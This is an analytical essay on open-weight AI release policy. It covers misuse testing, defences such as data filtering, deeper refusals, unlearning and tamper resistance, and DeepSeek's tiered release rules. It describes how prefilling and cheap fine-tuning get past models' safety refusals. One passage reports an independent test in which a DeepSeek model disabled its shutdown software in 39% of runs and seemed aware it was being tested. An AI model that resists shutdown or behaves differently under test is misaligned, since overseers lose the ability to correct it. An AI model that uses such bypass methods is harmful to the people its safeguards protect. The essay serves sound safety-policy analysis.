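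Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He wants the tests to settle such questions.

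Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the campaign, sells chips that run these models, and many other signatories build products on the models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Google and OpenAI do too, but they signed anyway, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Commercial interest therefore doesn't fully explain who took which side.

The two texts agree on more than the dispute suggests. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated only after somebody has suffered it, protections would come too late for released weights, which nobody can take back. If showing the harm in a test is enough, the signatories could accept much of what Amodei proposes, although they might still object to making it mandatory.

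Neither side can use its favourite example to show in general whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face example shows that defenders sometimes need an open-weight model in cybersecurity, but it provides very little evidence about pandemics, where Amodei's argument is more persuasive.

### Could withholding a model make things worse?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further than the signatories. He argues that restricting access to open-weight models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. People who can't get a model through official channels, he says, will use unofficial ones or turn to providers in countries with weaker rules, so their activity will move to places where nobody can inspect it.

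His evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, despite export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

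These cases show that people get around bans, but not that the bans made things more dangerous. The smuggling figure doesn't measure how many chips the controls kept out, and the survey was about public AI tools, many of which are hosted services.

Withholding a model can reduce harm even if most people find a substitute. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people would misuse a model if its developer published it. If the developer withholds it, 80 of them use another model and 20 give up. Withholding the model then increases harm only if the 80 do, on average, more than 1.25 times as much harm with the substitute as they would have done with the original. An older, less capable substitute is unlikely to have that effect, but one that is about as capable and has much weaker safeguards could. Hedlin fears roughly this outcome if America abandons open weights, because he expects people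 around the world would then use Chinese models, which he considers more dangerous.

Gomes's argument is strongest when a good substitute already exists, and weakest for a model that would be the most capable open-weight model in the world. It also applies better to a government restricting models that people can already download than to a developer deciding whether to publish a new one, because people can't share copies of unpublished weights unless someone steals them.

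Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because users can undo a model's safety training even on a hosted service that lets them train it further. He cites researchers who did this to an OpenAI model for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the data people use to train its hosted models, or stop offering further training, and developers can do neither once people have downloaded a model.

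He would rather put the controls in the chips, which could, for example, keep a verifiable record of training runs above a certain size. He concedes that older chips without such controls would remain in use for years, and that it would be hard to get manufacturers to take part. His criticism of European law also applies to such a record. He objects to the law's reliance on computing thresholds because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. A record of large training runs would miss that removal for the same reason, and it would also miss prefilling, which involves no training.

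He still describes safety evaluations, red-teaming and staged release as a useful first filter. He also expects less activity to become hidden when people who can't have unrestricted access get a monitored alternative.

### Testing is much cheaper than withholding

The arguments for openness are mainly arguments against withholding weights altogether. A hospital that gets the model two weeks later because the developer was testing it loses very little of the benefit, whereas it would lose all of it if it never got the model.

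The invented model from the earlier example does 10 units of good a month for ten months. Withholding it loses all 100 units, while delaying release by two weeks for testing loses about 5. Telling people how well its refusals hold up against prefilling loses almost none. The test is worth doing if it can be expected to prevent more than 5 units of harm, even if the model's benefits are so much greater than its harm that the developer clearly should not withhold it.

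A slow test would seriously reduce the benefits of release. If the model in the example had to wait four months, it would lose 40 of its 100 units. The technology investor David Sacks objects to what he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones that face no such requirement. Governments therefore have good reason to keep any required tests quick. Amodei looks favourably on proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

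But Sacks is objecting to queues at a government agency. A developer can run its own tests without a queue while it prepares the release. A small company that can't afford a study like OpenAI's can still run a prefilling test.

A developer that publishes a high success rate for prefilling may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing and lose customers, even if the competitor's model is just as vulnerable. But a developer that defends open weights because they allow outside scrutiny can't easily justify keeping its own results private.

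## Making weights harder to misuse before they are published

A prefilling test measures how easily people can get past a model's refusals, but it doesn't make the refusals stronger. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so whether a developer ought to strengthen them depends partly on whether it can.

Developers have four main ways to make published weights harder to misuse. Some apply before or after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

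| Defence | What the developer does | Against prefilling | Against further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper refusals | trains the model to decline even after a reply has begun to comply | helps directly | hardly helps |
| Data filtering | removes hazardous documents before pretraining | helps, because the model has less to reveal | helps until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Unlearning | trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge | helps while the knowledge stays suppressed | usually fails quickly |
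| Tamper resistance | trains the model so that later changes have less effect | doesn't help by itself | may slow an attacker down |

### Refusals that hold beyond the opening

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the start of a reply, so the model gets little training in stopping once it has begun to comply.

A developer can add that practice. For the model that mustn't spoil detective novels, the developer would write the opening of a reply that is about to name the murderer, then a continuation that breaks off and declines. The developer would train the model to produce the continuation but not the opening, since training on the opening would teach it to give spoilers. The training data would also include harmless prefilled openings for the model to finish normally.

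It matters how soon the model stops after a compliant opening. Suppose it has a 2% chance of stopping at each sentence. It would then stop somewhere in a 20-sentence reply about 33% of the time. If training raised the chance to 20% per sentence, it would stop about 99% of the time, but only about half the time within the first three sentences. If the harmful part comes early, the model may write it before refusing.

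This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers devise attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), developers report that another kind of attack, prompt injection, succeeds slightly less often than it used to, but attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and at least one of 50 would succeed about 97% of the time. A host might notice someone making 50 attempts on a model it runs, but it wouldn't see attempts on a downloaded copy.

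Prefilling is a different attack, so these figures can't show how well training would work against it. The evidence from released models is discouraging, although some large reasoning models in the FAR.AI study partly resisted generic versions of prefilling. GLM-5.3, which came out half a year later, resisted very little.

Deeper refusals could also make a model less useful. A novelist who asks the model to continue a scene in which a villain makes a threat doesn't want it to break off and apologise. A developer can check for this by giving the model harmless prefilled replies before and after the training and counting how many it fails to finish.

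Even if the training worked perfectly, someone could still retrain the model and remove the deeper refusals like any others.

### Removing hazardous material before training

A model can't reveal information it never learned, so a developer can search the training text for hazardous material, such as documents about making weapons, and remove it before training. Casper and colleagues write that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

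In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They used a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, to find the harmful material, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, but they kept their useful abilities.

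Losing a third of the advantage over guessing is a smaller effect than it may sound. Suppose the test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and an unfiltered model scores 55%, or 30 points more. Taking away a third of that advantage leaves 20 points, so the filtered model would score 45%. It would still know a good deal that its developer had hoped to keep from it.

A 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues produced more durable results. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that filtering the training data significantly reduced what the model knew about biological threats. They also report that the model resisted thousands of steps of further training, each of which adjusts the weights once, usually after several examples. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

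An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to avoid. Out of a billion documents, 100,000 are hazardous. A filter catches 99% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the others. It misses 1,000 hazardous documents and removes about 10 million harmless ones, so about 99% of what it removes is harmless. Losing 1% of the collection may not matter much overall, but if most of the loss is ordinary biology, the model may become worse at helping students and doctors. A more lenient filter would remove less ordinary biology but let more hazardous documents through.

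Developers may find out that they got the balance wrong only after a long training run, and then they might have to start again. Casper and colleagues are also unsure whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need much stricter filters. A large model might piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that look harmless individually.

Filtering doesn't always work, either, and seems to have made little difference to gpt-oss's abilities in biology. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how developers filter the data, but developers often don't report in their model cards how much they removed, which makes comparison difficult.

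How well filtering works also depends on what the developer wants to remove. It seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering, and worse for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as writing insults. This is probably because a field contains many facts that a model can't easily guess, while any model that has learned ordinary English already knows most of what it needs to insult people.

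Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a defence against prefilling, because prefilling a reply doesn't give the model the missing knowledge. However, someone can put that knowledge in the request. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Models that search the web may find such material themselves.

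Filtering is still of some use. A person who already has the right paper has much of the help that the model could have given, while others may make little progress because they don't know which paper to look for. Experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web. The same may be true of models, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

An attacker can also train the knowledge back in. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also has to collect suitable training material, and nobody knows how hard that is. For dangerous biology, it could be a much larger obstacle than the cost of computing.

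### Unlearning and resistance to alteration

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can do it after pretraining. The developer trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject while also training it on other subjects so that it doesn't forget them. If this works, the model behaves as though its training data had never covered the chosen subject.

Unlearning usually seems to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which researchers reversed unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. They consider filtering more robust, but describe technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall. Researchers have also tried to suppress whole concepts, such as violence, in a model's internal workings, but people with the skill to retrain the model can often reverse that too.

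Tamper-resistant training includes simulated attacks on the model. The developer might retrain a copy of the model for harmful use, as an attacker would, and measure how quickly the harmful ability returns. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would take longer, and repeats the process many times.

Tamper resistance hadn't clearly improved much by 2026. In a March review, Casper and colleagues found that inventors of tamper-resistance defences often report that a model withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other people tested the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, so these figures don't show exactly how much weaker the defences turned out to be, but they are a good reason not to rely on inventors' own tests.

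One likely reason defences fail is that their inventors train against a narrow range of attacks, and somebody else tries a different one. Besides retraining models, people compress them, merge them with others or cut parts out. Any of these changes can weaken a model's protections, and a defence against one may fail against another.

The stronger defences also do more damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency, and models that withstand several rounds of retraining tend to lose a good deal of both. A developer would find it hard to justify releasing a less capable model to delay an attacker by a few hours.

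Some researchers would rather teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that it gives wrong answers instead of none. But a model with a wrong idea about one chemical reaction may also reason wrongly about harmless ones. According to Casper and colleagues, such changes to a model's beliefs also don't carry over reliably to new situations and are hard to make on a large scale.

Unlearning may have one advantage over filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that some unlearning techniques stopped the model from using hazardous information supplied in the request, which filtering alone didn't do. But further training could remove this protection, so combining unlearning with filtering would still mainly stop people who don't retrain models.

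With enough training on enough data, people can undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues accept this and think developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome enough, though they aren't sure even that is possible. The burden would have to deter everyone who might otherwise publish a copy without the safeguards.

### Why biology is easier to filter than cybersecurity

Most users never need to know how to make a virus more dangerous. Material on how to do so is fairly specialised, so a developer can remove much of it from the training data without affecting the model's ability to write letters, plan holidays or explain how vaccines work. The material overlaps with legitimate research, so some virologists will find the model less helpful.

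In cybersecurity, the overlap is much greater. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit a flaw in a program has to find it first. To confirm that the flaw is real, a defender may have to show that an attack on it would work. Most of the underlying skill is ordinary programming, which is among the main things people pay for. Bengio and colleagues use strong coding ability as their example of a capability that is useful for both legitimate work and attacks.

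Attacks also depend on general working habits, and poor habits caused many of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's cyber tests. A developer that makes its next model more patient and organised will probably also make it better at attacking networks, even if the training data contains nothing about attacks.

A developer that filters cyber material from its data removes only part of what makes a model dangerous. In their review, Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skill.

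### Models with reduced cyber ability

Three Chinese companies have tried it anyway. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It kept general coding. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

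Moonshot also made a very useful comparison between the model and a similar version that hadn't had this treatment. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still succeeded about four times out of five, and an attacker can let it try again when it fails. Nobody had independently verified the results when Moonshot announced them.

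K3.1 Pro also did better on this test than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the filtering reduced the improvement without cancelling it. Kimi K3 was already strong. CAISI found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a different test of developing attacks on software, and did better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in this field as of June 2026. Filtering can therefore reduce a new model's cyber ability and still leave it more useful to an attacker than anything its developer has published before.

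Moonshot says it doesn't want to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. If that frontier includes closed models, as the word "absolute" suggests, the company could stay within that limit and still publish the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks.

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, also tried to make its Hy4 model less useful for attacks before publishing the weights. Tencent (2026) announced the model on 4 November and promised to publish its weights and system cards, which describe a model and its testing, in the coming days. The weights followed on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

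Tencent says the only cybersecurity material it used to train Hy4 was defensive. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists what the company filtered out, including material on developing attacks, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). In a longer version of the same story, Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. The company also concluded that the model couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments.

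Defenders also use reverse engineering and penetration testing, so a model with little training in offensive methods might have been less help to Hugging Face when the company investigated the attack on its network. Developers that filter this material out of training data should measure how much defensive ability the model loses.

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) relays an account from the company's official page. Alibaba says it removed data for offensive tasks, kept data for finding, checking and repairing flaws, and took further steps to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its internal experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use.

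But Alibaba didn't publish Qwen4-Max's weights, although it had published those of earlier flagship Qwen models (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Qwen4-Max therefore isn't evidence that filtering makes a powerful model safe to publish. Alibaba does plan to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to the Vietnamese article *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*.

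Concern about misuse may not have been these companies' only motive. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson connect the new models with that proposal in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The motive doesn't affect how well the filtering works, but it gives the companies a reason to emphasise the reduction in cyber capabilities, which makes outside tests more important.

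Such tests should include an attempt to restore the missing ability. If an outside team could bring K3.1 Pro from 81% back to 90% with a day's training, the filtering would offer very little protection against a skilled attacker. If it took months and a large collection of specialist material, other developers ought to copy Moonshot's filtering.

Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Repairing those weaknesses doesn't make the model less capable, but it leaves fewer flaws for the model to exploit, and nobody can undo the repairs by retraining the model.

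Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". That assessment may be too favorable for cybersecurity, where, at least by Moonshot's figures, the model kept most of the ability the company was trying to reduce.

### What a developer can be expected to do

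A developer that already trains its model to refuse can include prefilled replies in that training without much extra work, then use the prefilling test to see whether it helped. If the model answered 90% of harmful requests with prefilling before the training and 85% afterwards, the developer should say so and not advertise the model as resistant. It might reasonably skip the training for a small model if copies with the refusals removed are likely to appear within days.

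It is reasonable to expect a company that does its own pretraining to filter out dangerous biology. If filtering took 1% of the computing power, it would cost about $42,000, based on the $4.2 million estimated for gpt-oss. Staff time and mistakes would add to that, but a company that spends millions on training a model can surely afford it.

The developer has to decide to filter the data before pretraining starts, though, because filtering it later means training the model again. Prefilling has been publicly known for long enough that developers can plan for it by then and filter on the assumption that people will get past the refusals. A small firm that adapts somebody else's model can't filter the original training data without retraining either, but it can choose a model whose developer did the filtering.

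No one knows how to make weights that can't be altered, so it would be unreasonable to demand them. Developers may still want to try unlearning or tamper-resistant training, particularly if it hardly affects the model's other abilities. But they shouldn't consider the model safer because of either method until people outside the company have seriously tried to undo it.

For cybersecurity, filtering is worth trying, but the developer should publish a comparison like Moonshot's and report any loss of defensive ability. Many developers publish much less. According to a report by the research company SemiAnalysis, cited in the Vietnamese article, leading Chinese developers had released safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%).

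Developers can also help businesses that run the unaltered model by publishing a filter with it. The French company Mistral has released one called Shieldstral, which The Next Web describes as a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Attackers can run the model without the filter, but it would suit a business that offers prefilling to its customers.

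## How test results become a release decision

After a developer has filtered its training data, strengthened its model's refusals and tested the model, it still needs a rule for deciding whether to publish the weights. The rule needs to settle which scores count, who decides, and what the company does if the results are bad.

Suppose a developer has a new model that is strong in cybersecurity and ordinary in everything else. The model declines most harmful requests, but the developer knows that it usually complies when someone prefills its reply. On a test of attack skills, the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best model of any kind scores 75. Several companies and research groups have published rules that would apply to this model. The developer could reach different release decisions under different rules, and even under the same rule.

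### DeepSeek's three tiers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its rule on 3 December 2026, a year after it released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests. The 12-page policy summary, which 程 (2026) describes in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company then compares the model with the best open-weight models and with the best models overall, which it calls the frontier.

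| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Whether DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight model | yes |
| L2 | equal to the best open-weight model or better, but below the frontier | only after a red-line analysis, strict precautions, tests without guardrails and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | at the frontier or beyond it | no, unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company documents it internally |

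A red line marks a risk that the company considers unacceptable. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains that the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after all precautions. At L2, DeepSeek also considers a staged release and prefers precautions that keep working after publication.

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each risk area, so a model that trails the leaders in general rankings can still face strict conditions because of one dangerous skill. According to Inc. Russia, a model belongs in L3 if it matches the leading closed systems in even one area. The invented model's mediocre biology skills therefore don't offset its cyber skills.

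It's less clear which models DeepSeek tests without guardrails. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without service filters. 程 and the technology site IT之家 list such tests among the conditions for L2. If DeepSeek had to run them only on L2 models, it could wrongly place a model in L1 and skip the tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

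DeepSeek also decides separately on hosted access. Exame reports that approval to offer a model through the website or the API doesn't authorise publishing the weights. This is sensible because DeepSeek can run filters and close accounts on its own service. It could sell access to the invented model while keeping the weights private.

### One model in all three tiers

The tier depends on how the testers run the model. Suppose the hypothetical developer follows DeepSeek's policy and tries three methods, all with the service filters off.

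| How the testers run the model (all numbers invented) | Cyber score | Resulting tier |
|---|---|---|
| They ask plainly, and the model often refuses | 45 | L1 |
| They prefill its replies | 70 | L2 |
| They use worst-case fine-tuning | 78 | L3 |

If the testers only make plain requests, the developer may publish the weights. If the testers fine-tune the model first, the developer may not publish them unless it can show a safety margin. The model has the same underlying abilities in the first two rows, which differ because of a weakness the developer already knew about.

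Testing a model "without guardrails" can mean switching off only the service filters, or also removing the model's trained refusals. A developer that switched off only the filters could honestly report testing without guardrails, even though the model's score still depended on refusals.

DeepSeek's question about what a model tends to do creates a similar problem. As 刘 explains, the company distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so. That distinction makes sense for loss of control, where the fear is that a model will do something nobody asked for, but much less sense for deliberate misuse, because anyone with the weights can change the tendency, and prefilling can change it for a single reply without training.

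Even in tests of loss of control, a model's tendencies can depend heavily on its instructions. The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Whoever runs a downloaded copy writes those instructions. Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour may differ from both figures.

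The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is clearer about which score to use. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it through further training. For the invented model, that score is 78, regardless of how often it refuses plain requests.

A developer should also test the comparison models in the same way, which is difficult when they are closed. American and British government testers have had access to closed models with the safeguards switched off, but a competitor like DeepSeek presumably hasn't. If the best closed model refused many of the test's tasks, it might score 50 instead of 75. The invented model would then reach L3 even with prefilling alone, though this mistake would at least be on the cautious side.

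### Other models as the yardstick

DeepSeek's tiers change whenever someone releases a better model. If a rival published an open-weight model that scored 80 on the cyber test, the invented model would drop to L1 even on its worst-case score of 78, though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

There is a good argument for this. Attackers could already download the rival's model, so withholding the weaker one would achieve little. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upward. If the best open-weight model is already too dangerous, a slightly weaker one can pass without anyone having to check whether it is too dangerous as well.

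DeepSeek has a partial remedy. 程 reports that each of its risk estimates records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the release adds, and how much successive releases add together. The last item could reveal a gradual rise in danger that separate comparisons miss. The policy would be stronger if a large cumulative increase automatically triggered a red-line analysis, whatever the model's tier.

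A boundary set by another model's score can also be very thin. DeepSeek released the finished version of V4 Pro in August 2026, before the policy existed. OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가* compares its scores with those of Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at the command line) | 87.9 | 88.0 |
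| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 62.7 | 70.0 |

V4 Pro, a real model, therefore has roughly the same profile as the invented one. It is level with a leading closed model in cybersecurity and behind it elsewhere. If Fable 5 had been the frontier and CyberGym the only cyber test, V4 Pro would have been in L3 by a margin of 0.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, which measures skills that attackers also use, it would have been in L2 by a margin of 0.1 points.

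Differences this small are almost no evidence of which model is better. If each CyberGym score had a standard error of 2 points, the chance that V4 Pro was the better of the two would be about 53%. A developer that wanted the lower tier could choose tests that put its model there. It would be safer to choose the tests before seeing any results, and to apply the stricter tier whenever the scores are too close to tell apart.

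### What society can withstand

Tse and colleagues base their threshold on four dimensions of risk:

- **Deployment environment** is where people use the model and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as criminals, careless users or faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
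- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider the dimensions together rather than set a pass mark for each.

For the invented model, the developer would ask who can afford to run it and whether companies have fixed the kinds of flaw it is good at finding. The model might be too dangerous to release in March but acceptable in September, after a big effort to update hospital computers. DeepSeek's tiers wouldn't reflect that change, although its red-line analysis might.

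The framework also calls for lower triggers for open-weight models. A host can tolerate a more capable model because monitoring and account bans reduce some of the risk. To use invented numbers, if a cyber score of 75 triggered extra precautions for a hosted model, a score of 65 might trigger them for an open-weight one. Developers choose their own numbers, and the trigger for open models can rise over time if users of those models get better at finding and reporting threats.

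Resilience seems to be the right thing to care about, since the same attack does little harm to a well-defended hospital and a lot to a badly defended one. But no quick test can measure a country's resilience. A developer eager to publish could make an optimistic estimate of how quickly hospitals install updates, and the estimate would be hard to disprove. DeepSeek's comparison with other models is cruder, but outsiders can check it more easily.

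The two documents also differ on loss of control. DeepSeek assesses it for every release. Tse and colleagues adopt red lines for it but leave it off their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk. They would add it to the list if such evidence appeared.

### What a bad result leads to

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it doesn't go ahead with that release. It can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

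The hypothetical developer could publish a smaller version that scores 55 even after worst-case fine-tuning, which would put it in L1. Removing the capability from the full model is less reliable. Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro still succeeded about four times out of five on the company's own cyber test. A developer that removes the capability should test the altered model as if it were a new one.

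Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, with documentation and some attention to what happens afterwards. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer restricts or stages access. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are published, defenders and hosting platforms have to respond.

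The invented model probably belongs in the yellow zone, or in the red zone if its worst-case score crosses a red line for cyberattacks. Better refusals couldn't move it to green, because the green zone requires that versions stripped of safeguards or maliciously retrained be acceptable too. It could move to green only if it were less capable, if society were better defended, or if new evidence showed that the developer had overestimated the danger.

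Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling after comparing it mainly with other open-weight models. It has a simpler rule for more capable models, which is that at each step it wants to choose the most open option the evidence supports. The company asks what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible the model is, what happens if someone removes its guardrails, and whether defenders are ready. A model that it holds back today may become safe enough to publish later.

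*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes a tiered approach in which a model's openness depends on how well its developer has demonstrated safety. Developers would open a model only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be effectively mitigated. They would restrict access or withhold the model where there is a credible threat of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* also warns against one rule for all open-weight models, because some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

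The rules differ most in what they measure, while all four leave the decision with the developer.

| Rule | Main test | Who decides | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | ability compared with other models, then distance from a red line | DeepSeek, with its ethics committee's approval from L2 upward | pause, change the version or remove the capability |
| Tse and colleagues | risk compared with what society can absorb | the developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | restrict, stage or suspend the release |
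| Thinking Machines Lab | whether the evidence supports wider access | the company | stay at a less open stage and reconsider later |
| *Beyond the Binary* | demonstrated safety | the developer, within thresholds that outside experts help set | restrict access or withhold the weights |

If the invented developer took the score of 78 seriously and had no other evidence, none of these rules would let it publish the weights immediately, but all of them would still allow hosted or otherwise limited access. According to Exame, DeepSeek writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model but through which channel and under what conditions. Tse and colleagues write almost the same sentence, so DeepSeek may well have drawn on their framework.

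*Beyond the Binary* requires a developer to show that the risks are under control, and the existence of an equally risky model is not evidence of that. This is a heavier burden than at DeepSeek's L1, where a developer needs to show only that a better open-weight model exists.

### Staged release as a decision rule

In a staged release, the hypothetical developer might first give the model to 20 vetted security companies, then offer it to everyone through a monitored service, and finally publish the weights. This works as a decision rule only if the developer says beforehand what it wants to learn at each stage and what would make it stop, because otherwise the stages only delay publication.

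The last stage is also the only one that the developer can't reverse. Tse and colleagues point out that an open-weight release exposes a model to every kind of attacker, with no way to exclude some of them. So the developer needs much stronger evidence for this stage than for the earlier ones.

Some of that evidence can't come from a hosted service, because its filters, account bans and perhaps a block on prefilling may prevent harm that a downloaded copy would allow. The vetted companies could provide this evidence if they had permission to control everything an owner of the weights controls.

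The stages can still give defenders a head start, but Thinking Machines Lab warns that they have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant, given how fast models improve. If the vetted companies need four months and a rival publishes an equal model after two, the last two months give those companies little advantage.

Z.ai went through stages like these with GLM-5.3, and prefilling still got past the model's refusals 92% of the time in Anthropic's tests. The stages may not have revealed the weakness, or Z.ai may have known about it and published anyway. Publishing anyway would be defensible if Z.ai had good evidence that even a stripped copy posed an acceptable risk, and whether it had that evidence matters much more than the number of stages. Under the framework Z.ai later helped to write, full release requires such evidence.

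### How large a safety margin has to be

At L3, the release decision depends on the safety margin. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. 程 lists measuring the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

An example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose experts put the red line at 85 on the cyber test. The invented model scores 78 after worst-case fine-tuning, and the developer estimates that this figure has a standard error of 5 points. A precise rule would be to publish only if

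78 + *k* × 5 < 85,

where *k* says how cautious the developer wants to be. With *k* = 1, the left side is 83, and the developer may publish. With *k* = 2 it is 88, and the developer may not. Both versions require a safety margin, and both developers could document theirs. A policy that demands a margin but gives no *k* hasn't yet decided the case.

If test errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely to be too high or too low, there is about an 8% chance that the model's true score is above the red line. The real chance is probably higher, since testers miss abilities more often than they imagine them. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on the harm a model above the line could cause. That risk might be acceptable if the harm is website defacement, but certainly not if it is attacks on hospitals.

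A known weakness such as prefilling can make the documented margin misleading, even if the record looks careful. If the developer had used the plain score of 45, it would have recorded a margin of 40 points instead of the real 7.

Tse and colleagues say that the margin has to be set differently for open-weight models, and that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for these models than for hosted ones. In the formula, more uncertainty means a larger standard error. If the standard error were 8 points instead of 5, even *k* = 1 would be enough to stop the release. Tse and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be either.

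The lack of numbers is understandable, because nobody has a reliable scale for mass manipulation or loss of control, and an invented number could give false confidence. But a developer doesn't need a scale to write down, before the tests, which results would stop the release. For example, it could write, "We won't publish if the model completes any of these five attacks without help." A developer that waits for the results will be tempted to decide that whatever margin it has is enough.

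### Who decides and who can check

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. The committee may also invite outside experts, as 刘 reports.

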